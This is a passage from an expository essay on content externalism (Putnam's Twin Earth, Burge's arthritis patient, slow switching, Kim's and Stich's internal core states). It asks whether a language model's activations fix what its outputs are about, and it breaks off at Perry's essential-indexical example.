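# Can a learned system's internal states fix what its outputs are about?

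## Why might an internal state fail to fix what it is about?

Content externalism is the view that what a thought or sentence is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's present inner condition, such as the liquid in the local rivers, the way other people use a word, or the thinker's own past. Content internalism is the opposing view that the thinker's inner condition alone settles what the thought or sentence is about. Most people start out as internalists. Descartes, in his First Meditation, supposed that his perceptions and beliefs could be just as they are even if the world were nothing like he took it to be, which raises the question of what those beliefs would then be about. In the 1970s the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge described imaginary cases that convinced many of their colleagues that internalism is false of most ordinary thoughts. According to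 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, externalism is now the more popular position, though internalists continue to resist it.

The same question applies to machines that learn. A language model computes with numbers that stay the same wherever the computer is, and from them it produces sentences that seem to be about Paris or penicillin. Either those numbers alone determine what the sentences are about, or something else must help determine it.

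### Content, reference and duplicates

Suppose that Maria, waiting for her kettle, believes that the water in it is hot. The *content* of her belief is what the belief represents: what it is about (the water in the kettle) and what it says of it (that it is hot). Her belief is true if the water is hot and false if it is not, so anyone who knows the content knows what the world would have to be like for Maria to be right. *Reference* is a narrower notion. It is the thing or kind in the world that a word or thought picks out, and Maria's word "water" refers to water. (Philosophers also speak of a word's extension, the set of everything the word is true of. For "water" that is all the water there is, not only what Maria has seen.)

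An *intrinsic property* of a thing is one that any exact duplicate must share, whatever its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a penny, whose shape is arguably intrinsic. Being in somebody's pocket is not intrinsic, because a perfect copy of the penny could lie in a drawer. Likewise, the pattern of firing in Maria's brain is intrinsic to her, but her standing in a kitchen is not. A *duplicate* of a system is another system with all the same intrinsic properties.

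Egan's rough definition of supervenience, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, is that states of one type supervene on states of another if the former cannot differ without a corresponding difference in the latter. The picture on a screen supervenes on the colours of the pixels, because the picture cannot change unless the colour of some pixel does. *Narrow content*, if there is any, is content that supervenes on a thinker's intrinsic properties, so all duplicates must share it. *Broad content* is content that duplicates in different surroundings may not share. To find out whether the content of Maria's belief about her kettle is narrow or broad, we imagine a duplicate of her in different surroundings and ask whether the duplicate believes the same thing.

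Language models are routinely duplicated, which happens to people only in science fiction. A model's *weights* are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Its *prompt* is all the text it is processing, including the conversation so far. The model uses the weights and the prompt to compute more numbers, its *activations*, layer by layer, and uses the last of these to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program picks a piece, adds it to the prompt and computes again. Anyone who copies the weights to a second machine and supplies the same prompt gets the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. A model can therefore have a duplicate on every machine that can run it, whatever the machine's surroundings.

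### Oscar and his twin

The most famous duplicate in the literature comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is very much like Earth, except that the liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst is not H2O. It has a complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, and at normal temperatures nobody can distinguish it from water without a laboratory. In 1750, neither planet has the chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth looks like him, feels what he feels and has the same interior monologue. Each of them says "water is wet". Putnam concludes that Oscar's word refers to H2O and his twin's refers to XYZ, although neither man could have said so and nothing inside them differs.

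Putnam argued that what "water" referred to in 1750 depended on chemistry that nobody yet knew, because of how people teach such words. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", and the learner gathers, roughly, that water is whatever is the same liquid as this. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their actual makeup, which may take a century of research to discover. So an English traveller who reached Twin Earth in 1750 would have called the liquid there "water" and been wrong by the standard already built into his own word. Putnam compared "water" with words such as "here" and "now", whose reference shifts with the place or time of speaking. Water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around here, and "here" is a different place for Oscar than for his twin.

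In steps, the argument runs:

1. Oscar and his twin share all their intrinsic properties.
2. Oscar's "water" refers to H2O, and his twin's refers to XYZ.
3. So the reference of a word does not supervene on the speaker's intrinsic properties.
4. If the meaning of a word settles its reference, then meaning does not supervene on them either.

The fourth step has an "if" in it because Putnam was attacking two traditional assumptions together. The first was that knowing a word's meaning is being in a certain psychological state, one that doesn't presuppose that anyone or anything besides the thinker exists. The second was that meaning settles extension. Together they imply that the psychological state settles extension. The twin case refutes this, and a philosopher can respond by giving up either assumption. For the word "I", Putnam gave up the idea that meaning settles reference: when Oscar and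 his twin each think "I have a headache", they refer to different people, but that is no reason to say that each has a different concept of himself. For "water", he kept that idea and concluded that the twins mean different things.

Putnam was writing about words, but Colin McGinn and Burge soon pointed out that his argument also applies to thoughts. Oscar's sentence expresses what he believes, so if the sentence is true just in case H2O is wet, his belief has the same truth condition. His twin's belief is true just in case XYZ is wet. The reference entry *Content, Mental* supports this difference by noting that if the two men met and learned the chemistry, they would agree that their sentences had been true under different conditions.

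The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which makes two assumptions. The first is that people use "water" for a kind of stuff with a hidden nature, and not for anything clear and drinkable. Putnam thought this obvious from the way people use words like "gold". Suppose Archimedes had found a metal that passed all his tests for gold but behaved unlike his other samples when melted. Putnam thought Archimedes would have come to doubt that it was gold, rather than insist that passing the tests is all there is to being gold. The second assumption is that the local samples share a nature, which is a fact about the planet. The word "jade", for example, covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Putnam conceded that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, it would have been right to say that there are two kinds of water. Oscar's word would then have covered both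 liquids. So the surroundings help determine how much they contribute to reference.

Step 1 has a flaw, because people consist mostly of water. If there is no H2O on Twin Earth, Oscar's twin is full of XYZ and is not an exact duplicate. Philosophers usually dismiss this as an accident of the example, which is reasonable because Putnam had other examples without the flaw. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of each was the same (roughly, a common deciduous tree). Yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. On a Twin Earth where the two words are swapped, Putnam's duplicate refers to beeches when he says "elm". This duplicate can match him molecule for molecule, since elms, unlike water, are not part of the human body. Putnam's slogan, "Cut the pie any way you like, 'meanings' just ain't in the head!", came from this case.

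The elms do more than repair the flaw, though, since they bring in a different part of the surroundings. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told H2O from XYZ, so only the natural environment, the liquid itself, can make the difference between Oscar's word and his twin's. With elms the difference comes through other people. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour: a community needs some members who can tell gold from brass or elms from beeches, and the rest use the words on the strength of the experts' ability. The ordinary speaker has nothing in his own head that would pick out the elms. (Someone who wants nature to do all the work and the duplication to be exact can have both, by choosing a mineral which the human body lacks and which no chemist of 1750 could analyse.)

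Such cases can also arise on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Ludlow: British and American English swap the names "chicory" and "endive" for two salad greens. A Briton and an American who cannot tell the greens apart may be alike internally in every relevant respect, but when both say that chicory is delicious, they are praising different vegetables.

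### The arthritis patient

Putnam's cases for externalism involve metals, trees and liquids. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended externalism beyond these with an example in which the natural environment stays the same.

A man has many correct or at least unremarkable beliefs about arthritis. He thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

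Burge then imagined the same man with the same life, up to the moment when he first reports his fear to the doctor. His body goes through the same events, he hears the same sounds at the same times, and he has the same pains and the same words running through his head. The only difference is that doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen in his community apply the word "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments, in and out of the joints, so the use that was a mistake before is now standard.

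Burge's third step was to interpret the imagined case. Nobody in the imagined community uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and it is hard to see where the patient could have picked up the notion. So in that community he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true, whereas his belief in the actual situation is false. His physical history and everything he feels are the same in both situations, so only the way other people use the word is left to explain the difference in what he believes.

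This case needs the premise that a person can have a belief without fully understanding its content. If so, the community can supply the part of the content that he doesn't grasp. In what philosophers call semantic deference, people intend their words to mean what better-informed speakers mean by them. The premise doesn't involve hidden natures, so the conclusion is general. Burge gave similar cases about sofas and contracts, which have no hidden structure to discover, and he held that colour adjectives, abstract nouns or verbs of action would have worked as well as the name of a disease.

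Burge's conclusion is easy to confuse with Putnam's slogan. A review of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that the slogan is misleading, because for Burge the thoughts are in the head and external reality only helps to settle which thoughts they are. Similarly, a grandmother can be in the kitchen although what makes her a grandmother is a grandchild in another city. An externalist can therefore grant that a belief is an internal state, located in a brain or a machine, and still deny that inspecting the brain or machine would reveal what the belief is about.

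### Slow switching

A person's surroundings can also change during their life. Suppose someone carries Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep and he never finds out. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching* summarises the usual judgement that his word "water" still refers to H2O on the first morning, because he learned it on Earth. He is therefore mistaken when he points at the XYZ in the sink and says "water". But if he stays, and drinks, washes in and talks about XYZ with people who have never known anything else, externalists often say that his word comes to refer to XYZ over time. Philosophers call the case slow switching because no sudden change inside him marks the shift in reference.

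Oscar's story alone does not separate content from intrinsic properties, because his brain changes over those years. Two comparisons do, if we ignore the water in everyone's body. The first compares the Oscar who moved with a duplicate who stayed on Earth and had a matching stream of experience. After ten years they are alike inside but refer to different liquids. The second compares the newly arrived Oscar with a native duplicate on the shore of the same lake. They share their intrinsic properties and their present surroundings, but their words still differ in reference because they learned them in different places. The surroundings that bear on content must therefore include past ones.

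Externalists have been vague about when the switch is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* distinguishes two accounts of what happens to Oscar. On one, his old concept gives way to a new one. On the other, he keeps the old concept and acquires a second, so that "water" means H2O when he recalls his childhood and XYZ when he calls the waiter. Jane Heal showed how hard it can be to choose. Suppose Oscar says that water is the only thing he drinks now, but that years ago he drank water fortified with gin, and assume that he uses the word in one sense throughout. If we start from the glass in front of him, his memory turns out to be about XYZ, which he never drank at the time. If we start from the memory, his remark about the glass turns out to be about H2O. Neither starting point has an obvious claim to priority. Heal suggests that the switch has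 happened once samples from the new place, which Oscar remembers and can recognise again, have become the standard for what counts as "water". Sanford Goldberg would interpret Oscar by his present environment unless there is a special reason not to, such as a very recent move or an intention to report a particular event on Earth.

Philosophers mostly discuss slow switching because it raises a problem about self-knowledge. Paul Boghossian argued that if Oscar cannot tell by reflection whether his thoughts concern H2O or XYZ, externalism deprives him of knowledge of his own mind. Burge replied that a judgement such as "I am now thinking that water is wet" verifies itself, because nobody can make it without thinking the thought it mentions. The reply works for that kind of judgement, but it gives Oscar no way to notice that this year's thought differs from one he had ten years ago. Some may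 count that as a serious drawback of externalism, but it is not yet a reason to think that the two thoughts have the same content.

### What internalists say in reply

Some critics reject the verdict on Twin Earth. Eddy Zemach doubted that anybody in 1750 who pointed at the water "around here" would have singled out H2O; in his view, Putnam simply stipulated that the word meant then what it means now. D. H. Mellor objected that the samples come too late to fix what a word refers to, since people choose specimens to fit what they already know about a kind. Externalists have answered by relying less on any initial act of pointing and more on long patterns of use, which also helps them explain how a word's reference can drift. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experimental philosophers have found that people do not all share the same intuitions about such cases. That weakens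 any argument that rests on intuition alone. It does less damage to externalists who also appeal to how scientists revise their classifications, or to one of the several theories on which a concept gets its content from causal relations to things in the world, though those theories have well-known problems.

Gabriel Segal raised a deeper objection. He granted that some concepts aim at natural kinds, but pointed out that some of these fail to pick one out. People have had concepts of witches, ghosts and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Since there is no phlogiston, no sample of it can have helped to settle what the concept was, yet chemists reasoned with the concept, and it partly explains what they did in their laboratories. The absence of phlogiston made no difference to their reasoning. Segal suggested that the presence of water should likewise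 make no difference to Oscar's, and that the concept which best explains what Oscar does will not depend on his environment.

Externalists can answer that even the absence of a thing makes a difference to content, but this answer raises difficulties. Imagine a Dry Earth, where what people take for water is a hologram. An externalist can say that a person there has an empty concept while Oscar has a full one. Philosophers commonly suppose that an empty concept is a disguised description, as "unicorn" amounts to "horse with a horn", whereas "water" has no such structure. If so, Boghossian argued, whether a concept has parts would depend on what is in the lakes, yet a concept's structure seems to depend only on what is in the head. Segal posed a dilemma. If the concept of a unicorn could not have been anything but empty, then unicorns are impossible in the way that round squares are, which few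 people believe (Saul Kripke came close to it). If the concept merely happens to be empty, then the description fixes its content, and the description is the same in every environment. Externalists such as Daniel Korman and Ted Parent have replied, and the matter is open.

Segal's examples show that not every kind concept gets its content from a sample, but they show less than he wanted, for two reasons. First, surroundings can supply more than samples. A student in 1770 who half understood phlogiston relied on his teachers, just as Burge's patient relies on his doctor, so the social environment may contribute to content even where the natural environment contributes nothing. Second, the step from phlogiston to water depends on the claim that people reason and act alike whether or not the kind exists. That claim concerns which features of a belief explain what the believer does, so one can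 accept it and still hold that Oscar's belief is about H2O and his twin's is not.

Segal found it odd to credit Burge's patient with the concept of arthritis when the patient does not know that arthritis is a disease of the joints. Segal thought it better to say that the patient has a different, wider concept, which the patient wrongly attaches to our word. If we call this concept "tharthritis", the patient believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh. He would believe the same in the other community, so the content of his belief does not change. Kent Bach supported this redescription by arguing that the strange inferences the patient is ready to draw are evidence that his notion is not the notion of arthritis. Tim Crane also supported it, arguing that the patient has the same beliefs in both situations because he has all the same dispositions to behave.

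The patient's reaction counts against this redescription. If he had meant tharthritis, his belief would have been true and the doctor's remark irrelevant, and he should have answered that he was talking about something else. Instead, he treats the doctor as having corrected him about the very disease he was worried about. According to Burge, people who use a shared language take on a responsibility to its conventions, so others take their words literally even when the speakers understand them imperfectly. Most people understand most technical words imperfectly, and if each misunderstanding produced a private concept, doctors and patients would seldom disagree about anything, because they would be talking about different things. Still, internalists have found a weakness in Burge's argument, which is that he never specified how much understanding is enough to have a concept. A man who thought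 that arthritis was a kind of sofa would not have the concept of arthritis, however willing he was to accept correction.

Crane's point about dispositions applies to the patient's disposition to defer, which is internal and the same in both communities. The communities differ in whom he would defer to and what those people would tell him. On this description, the internalist and the externalist are each partly right, because the patient has the disposition in either community, but the community completes it.

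### Dividing the state in two

That thought suggests a compromise, whose general form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls moderate internalism. On this view, the twins and the patient show that ordinary content is broad, but there is also narrow content. Jaegwon Kim, who asked what an exact replica of a person would share with the original, Stephen Stich and John Perry arrived at versions of a related idea, on which one describes the state first and its content afterwards. One part of a mental state is a *core state*, which depends only on the system's intrinsic properties. Outside it is a *periphery* of history, environment and community, and the core and periphery together settle the broad content. Oscar and his twin have the same core state when they think about what is in their glasses. Their beliefs differ because Oscar's periphery contains H2O and people who have dealt with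 it, while his twin's contains XYZ and people who have dealt with that. It does not follow that the core has content of its own, though Curtis Brown has surveyed attempts to give it some. The core might be just a mechanism that has content only in combination with its surroundings.

For a language model, an obvious candidate for the core is the activations it computes from a given prompt. Whether they can serve depends on whether internal states determine content and whether they explain behaviour, two questions that the literature on Oscar often conflates. Oscar and his twin are evidence that internal states do not determine content, at least for words like "water" and "elm". But they also suggest that internal states explain behaviour, since both twins reach for their glasses with the same muscle movements, and whatever goes on inside them seems enough to account for this. A state could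 also have content without explaining behaviour. For example, a pattern of activations might represent that the text is in French, as surely as anything in a network represents anything, and have no effect on the next word.

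## How did Kim and Stich separate a core state from its surroundings?

In *Psychophysical Supervenience*, Kim (1982) imagined a molecule-for-molecule replica of a living person and asked whether it would share the person's mental life. He thought most people would be strongly inclined to say yes. Stated as a thesis, their answer is that all of an organism's psychological states supervene on its physical states at the same moment, leaving aside relational facts such as its distance from the moon. Kim held that this thesis is false as stated and looked for a weaker one that is true.

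### What the replica lacks

The replica lacks quite a few of Kim's mental states. Kim remembered a jet fighter strafing him in a war more than twenty years earlier. His replica would claim to remember it too, and would have equally vivid imagery and the same nightmares. But nothing of the kind happened to the replica, so he neither remembers it nor knows that it happened.

Suppose that Kim is thinking of Vienna, and in particular of an old church he liked to visit there, and that someone puts the replica's brain in the same state. The replica now has the same image in his head and the same tendency to say "Vienna". Kim denied that the replica is thinking of Vienna, because the replica has never had any dealings with the city. He compared the replica to a man who has never heard of Vienna and who has exactly the same image, but from a church in his home town in Iowa. We would hardly say that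 this man is thinking of Vienna. Similarly, the replica can want some hamburger or other just as Kim does, but wanting to eat a particular hamburger requires some connection with it.

The remaining cases involve emotion, perception and action. Kim is glad that the Dean invited him to a party, but people can only be glad that something happened if it did happen, and nobody invited the replica. When Kim sees a tree, the replica does not see one, because he is still lying in the laboratory, even though his brain is in the same state. Kim also signs a cheque to pay off his mortgage. If the replica were given a blank cheque, he would produce a signature that no expert at the bank could distinguish from Kim's, but he has no bank account and no mortgage. Kim concluded that the replica is not paying off a mortgage or even signing a cheque.

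One response is to widen the physical base on which a mental state depends. If the base includes the organism's past as well as its present, remembering is no longer an exception, because a double whose whole life had matched Kim's would remember an attack of his own. For seeing a tree, the base would include the tree. Terence Horgan had widened the base as far as possible, claiming that two possible worlds alike in every physical detail are alike in every psychological one. Kim granted that this claim has broad metaphysical interest, but found it hard to say what it implies about any particular organism. He wanted a thesis that did not go outside the organism, so he kept the physical base small and restricted the range of psychological states it covered.

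### Internal states

Kim adapted a definition from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm to specify which states the restricted thesis covers. A property is *rooted outside the time* at which a thing has it if the thing cannot have it then without also existing at some earlier or later time. Examples are being divorced, being twenty years old and being a future president. Kim added a counterpart for objects. A property is *rooted outside the object* that has it if a thing cannot have the property unless some contingent object wholly distinct from that thing exists.

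The last clause needs both "contingent" and "wholly distinct". A contingent object is one that might not have existed. Some philosophers believe in things that exist necessarily, and without the word "contingent" every property would require those things to exist and so count as rooted outside. "Wholly distinct" excludes a thing's own parts, because a ball's shape is still its own even though the ball cannot be spherical without having parts.

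A property is *internal* if it is not rooted outside the time at which an object has it or outside the object itself. An internal state is someone's having an internal property at a time. Remembering is not internal, because it requires having existed earlier. Knowing that the moon is round is not internal either, because it requires the moon to exist. Thinking of Vienna requires both the city and some past contact with it.

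Belief was the hard case. Kim distinguished believing something of a particular object (belief *de re*) from believing that a proposition is true (belief *de dicto*). A person can have a *de re* belief about Mount Everest only if Mount Everest exists and the person has a suitable history with it. But people can believe that ghosts are malevolent even if there are no ghosts, and that the tallest man is a spy even if there are no spies. Kim therefore took *de dicto* belief to be generally internal. He also counted beliefs about oneself as internal.

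With these definitions he stated two theses:

- *The Supervenience Thesis*: every internal psychological state of an organism supervenes on the organism's internal physical state at the same time.
- *The Explanatory Thesis*: internal psychological states are the only psychological states that a theory needs in order to explain human behaviour.

The Supervenience Thesis alone might not matter much, because someone could accept it and still dismiss the internal states as a leftover of no interest to psychologists, who study people who remember wars and see trees. The Explanatory Thesis is meant to rule this out. Neither thesis implies that a person's internal states determine what the person is thinking about, since the replica shares Kim's whole brain state and still isn't thinking of Vienna.

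### Turning the knob

Kim's main example was a stove. He knows that turning a knob counterclockwise will light the burner. He wants it lit, so he turns the knob, and his knowledge helps to explain why. This knowledge is not internal, since he could not have it if the knob did not work the burner. If the burner is broken, he merely believes that turning the knob will light it, but he still turns the knob. Kim concluded that only the belief within the knowledge produces the action, and that the truth of the belief contributes nothing.

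An obvious objection is that he also turned on the burner, which he could not have done if his belief had been false. Kim agreed that turning on the burner entails that the burner goes on, but he denied that psychologists have to explain that action. They only have to explain why his hand turned the knob. Whether he thereby lit the stove, started dinner or started a house fire depends on facts outside psychology. So the Explanatory Thesis covers only *basic actions*, roughly the bodily movements that people can perform at will. This limit matters because people usually want explanations of actions like lighting the stove, and seldom of movements like rotating a wrist.

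The same analysis applies to remembering, which requires that the person existed earlier and, usually, that something else did too, such as the fighter plane. Kim called the state that remains without these requirements "seeming to remember". It might be an image, or a belief about the past accompanied by a feeling of familiarity, but it need not be conscious. If Kim stays away from air shows because he remembers the attack, his replica would stay away in the same circumstances because he seems to remember it.

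Anyone who sees a tree has some inner presentation of a tree, and people reach out, or answer "yes" when asked if they see one, whether or not the tree is real. When Kim and his replica sign, their hands make the same movement. More generally, Kim proposed that every noninternal state that helps to explain behaviour contains an *internal core state* that could explain it alone, and that the noninternal state explains behaviour only because of this core.

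### Two arguments for a core

A few worked examples do not show that every such state has a core, but Kim had a general reason to expect one. He held that causes act without gaps in space or time. A war that ended twenty years ago can move a man's hand today only through something in him today. He concluded that the immediate cause of behaviour must lie inside the organism, so the behaviour must have an explanation in terms of an internal state.

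This shows that there is an internal cause, but it might be purely physiological. Kim admitted that it is difficult to say why the cause should be psychological. Part of his answer was that if the internal state has all the causal powers of the noninternal one in producing behaviour, there seems to be no reason not to call it psychological too. Requiring all of these powers excludes the last nerve signals before the wrist turns, which are also an internal cause but which nobody would call a psychological state. Those signals produce only one movement, whereas a belief that the knob works the burner would lead to different movements if Kim wanted a cold stove, or if somebody asked him how to boil an egg.

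His other argument concerns what a person and a replica would do. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Kim and his replica share all their current internal physical properties.
2. They will soon have different experiences (one may be typing while the other plays tennis), but for now they have the same structure and so the same dispositions.
3. Among these are dispositions to respond to each type of stimulus with a certain type of behaviour.
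4. Other people respond differently, so this pattern needs an explanation, and the explanation will posit internal states that connect stimulus and response.
5. These internal states are psychological states.
6. Anyone who posits certain states to explain Kim's responses must, to be consistent, posit the same states to explain the replica's.
7. So Kim and his replica have the same psychological states.

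Step 5 is functionalism, the view that a psychological state is whatever internal state connects inputs with outputs in the right way. Kim adopted it for the sake of the argument but hesitated to accept it for all psychological states. He was thinking of conscious experience, since the raw feel of a pain may be more than its role in producing behaviour, and he found it hard to imagine a general argument that such feelings supervene.

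Because of step 6, the argument works only for states that the psychologist has already described without reference to the past or the surroundings. If the psychologist instead explained Kim's turning the knob by what Kim knows, consistency would seem to require crediting the replica with the same knowledge, which a replica made a minute ago has had no chance to acquire. The argument therefore supports the Supervenience Thesis only once the Explanatory Thesis has excluded such states.

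Supervenience would follow directly if a law of nature linked each type of mental event with one type of physical event, but Kim did not rely on such laws. Most philosophers had by then given up on them, largely because a person and a mollusc might both be in pain while quite different things went on in their bodies. Kim also thought that people believe in the laws because they already believe in supervenience, so citing the laws would add little. He conceded that the belief in supervenience seems to rest on broad metaphysical and methodological considerations that nobody had yet spelled out, with some support from known connections between mind and brain.

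### Stich's principle of autonomy

Kim derived his two theses by splitting a principle from Stephen Stich's work. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich (1978) called it the principle of psychological autonomy. It holds that the properties psychologists use to explain behaviour must supervene on the organism's current, internal physical properties. "Current" excludes the organism's history, and "internal" excludes its relations to its environment. Stich reported that every psychologist he had met thought the principle obviously true.

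Philosophers call the reasoning behind this separation the replacement argument. An exact replica of a person would behave as that person does, so anything the replica lacks cannot be needed to explain the behaviour. Stich gave the example of a student, Jones, who believes that there is no greatest prime number and therefore writes this in an exam. Jones may also know it. But if the person who told him had only been guessing, he would not have known it and would still have written the same answer. Stich called knowing, remembering and seeing "hybrid" properties. Each seems to combine something purely psychological, such as believing or seeming to remember, with something non-psychological, such as the belief being true or the memory trace having the right cause.

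Stich and Kim agree up to this point, but Stich also applied the principle of autonomy to belief itself. He assumed that a true belief and a false one are not the same belief. In one of his examples, an ancestor of his in 1700 hears from someone he trusts that lizards dissolve in water, and believes it. That belief is false. The ancestor's duplicate on Twin Earth hears the same words, but there "water" refers to XYZ, and some lizards there do dissolve in XYZ, so the duplicate's belief is true. By Stich's assumption, the two men have different beliefs. Yet they are physically identical, so by the principle of autonomy they share every property that could explain what they do. It follows that believing that lizards dissolve in water is not one of those properties.

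Stich constructed similar pairs for beliefs about other people, about oneself, and about where and when one is, which together make up a large share of what people believe. He concluded that if the principle is true, many everyday explanations, such as that a man rushed to the phone because he believed he had won the lottery, cannot be instances of psychological laws that mention beliefs. He didn't claim to have shown that there are no such laws.

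A defender of belief can reply that these beliefs are hybrids too, and that each contains a purer belief that all replicas share. Stich was willing to grant that such beliefs consist of something internal plus relations to the world, but he doubted that the internal part is a belief. The ancestor and his duplicate share everything internal, yet their beliefs are about different liquids, and one is true while the other is false. So the internal part does not determine a reference or a truth value. Stich concluded that it represents nothing, and he thought a state that represents nothing is not a belief. He admitted that this was not a proof. The internal part might still represent something less specific, even if it does not determine whether a belief is about H2O or XYZ.

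### Syntax in place of belief

In his 1983 book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich asked how people ordinarily decide whether two people believe the same thing. If they went by a belief's inner causal role, meaning its tendencies to interact with other mental states, stimuli and behaviour, then belief might suit a science concerned only with internal states. In the chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, he argued that people do not decide by causal role.

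Stich's best-known case is Mrs T, a woman his family employed when he was a child. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before she died, she could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was. Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. But Stich supposed that her illness had merely erased her other beliefs. If so, the remaining belief had kept its causal role, because it would have interacted with the others as it always had if someone could have restored them.

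Everyday judgement can also ignore large causal differences. If someone tells both a sighted man and Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, that there is a cat in the next room, and both accept it, most people would say that they now believe the same thing. Yet many sights and sounds could have given him that belief but not her. Stich warned that intuitions about belief shift with how one asks the question, and he did not want to rest his case on them alone.

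Stich therefore offered an account of what people do when they attribute beliefs. According to *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter, saying that Maria believes that the kettle is hot means roughly that she is in a state with the same content as the one that would lie behind my own words if I sincerely said "the kettle is hot". The speaker is always the standard of comparison. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, an essay in his collected papers, Stich (2011) says he wants belief attributions kept out of science because they vary with the context and the observer. He did not deny that they are useful in daily life.

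Stich proposed the syntactic theory of mind instead. A psychologist who adopts it has three tasks. The first is to specify a class of abstract objects with a formal structure, like the formulas of a system of logic. The second is to propose, for each organism, a mapping from types of brain state to these formulas. The third is to state laws about how brain states cause one another, using the formal relations between the formulas. One such law might be that a brain state mapped to "P" and one mapped to "if P then Q" tend together to cause one mapped to "Q". The psychologist can use this law without saying what "P" is about.

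Stich insisted that the syntax of a brain state depends on how the state interacts with other states and, in the version he preferred, with stimuli and behaviour too. One could not find it by examining the state by itself. The organism's physiology still fixes this syntax, so the man with the lizard and his duplicate have the same syntactic states, and the same explanation applies to both.

Egan (1989) rejected Stich's claim that syntactic theories can explain more than theories that appeal to content. She thought that appeals to content readily explain a large class of regularities in behaviour that syntax appears unable to explain. Stich's own example of Helen Keller helps to show why one might think so. By his preferred standard, Keller's state and the sighted man's belong to different syntactic types because they are connected to stimuli differently. But if both go next door to stroke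 the cat, it is natural to want a single explanation, and the obvious one is that both believe a cat is there. Stich could look for a looser standard that groups the two states together, but he would have to find one without using what the states are about.

Stich noted that the theory does not fit well with connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Language models are networks of this general kind, so his formulas can't simply be taken as a description of their activations.

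Kim and Stich therefore end up with different kinds of core state. Kim's remain recognisably psychological and have familiar names, such as believing and seeming to remember. Stich's have no everyday names, and a psychologist describes them without mentioning anything they might represent.

### Is belief internal?

The stove example works only if belief is a suitable core for knowledge, which requires belief to be internal. Kim thought it was internal because people can believe in ghosts even if there are none. This shows that a belief can exist without the thing it is about, but it might still depend on other things outside the believer. Burge's patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh partly because of how doctors use the word, though his belief is not about doctors. The same may hold of Kim's other example, the belief that the tallest man is a spy, since what counts as a spy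 depends at least partly on social practice.

Twin Earth also raises a problem for the definition of "internal". If a solitary thinker in a world containing nothing else could believe that water is wet, perhaps by working out a theory of hydrogen and oxygen, then the belief requires no other object and counts as internal. But Oscar has the belief and his duplicate lacks it, so the Supervenience Thesis is false. If a solitary thinker could not have the belief, it is not internal. The example then doesn't refute the thesis, but the thesis doesn't cover much of what Kim called belief in a proposition.

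A property can meet Kim's definition of internal even if exact duplicates can differ in whether they have it. David Lewis's example is being alone in the universe. Having this property does not require any other object to exist, so it counts as internal, but an exact duplicate with neighbours would lack it.

Suppose the stove runs on gas, and the cook believes that turning the knob will release gas. On a twin planet, stoves burn a different substance that people there call "gas", and the cook's duplicate has a belief about that substance. Both turn the knob. By the reasoning that replaced knowledge with belief, the difference between their beliefs contributes nothing to how their hands move, so the explanation should cite only what they share. Belief, the core of knowing, therefore needs its own core that doesn't depend on the surroundings. So does seeming to remember a jet fighter, if the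 thought of a jet fighter depends on the surroundings.

Kim said only that belief in a proposition is internal in general, so he could reasonably classify the troublesome beliefs as not internal and look for an internal core within them, as he had with knowledge. His causal argument still applies, since whatever moves the two cooks' hands is inside each of them. But then "believing that the knob releases gas" no longer names the core, and neither does any other familiar phrase. If Kim still wants to call the core psychological, he has to rely on what it does, which brings him closer to the functionalism that he hesitated to accept.

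Kim could also deny that the two cooks have different beliefs. Stich assumed that if one belief is true and another is false, they must be different beliefs. Kim rejected this assumption for beliefs about oneself, and he might say that each cook believes the same thing of whatever flows through the pipes around him. That is fairly plausible for "gas" and "water", which Putnam had already compared with "here". It is less plausible for the arthritis patient, who seems to be worrying about a disease and not about whatever his neighbours call "arthritis".

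The further core does not surprise Stich, who had already remarked in 1978 that the beliefs a person must share with every replica are far fewer than those philosophers class as *de dicto*. By a common test, a belief report is *de dicto* if swapping one name in it for another name of the same thing might make a true report false. Stich's belief that Saul Kripke was born in Nebraska passes this test, since he might not have recognised Kripke under another name. But his duplicate, on a planet where the man called "Saul Kripke" comes from a state called "South Dakota", does not share that belief. Stich can accept that belief is not a core, because he never needed it to be one. He does need a way of sorting internal states that explains behaviour without drawing on what the states are about, and Egan disputed whether syntax can provide it.

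## How do thoughts about "I", "here" and "now" separate a belief state from what is believed?

John Perry's way of sorting internal states meets Stich's requirement, at least for the thoughts people express with *indexicals*, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. Perry developed it in the philosophy of language and was not thinking about replicas.

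### The trail of sugar

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

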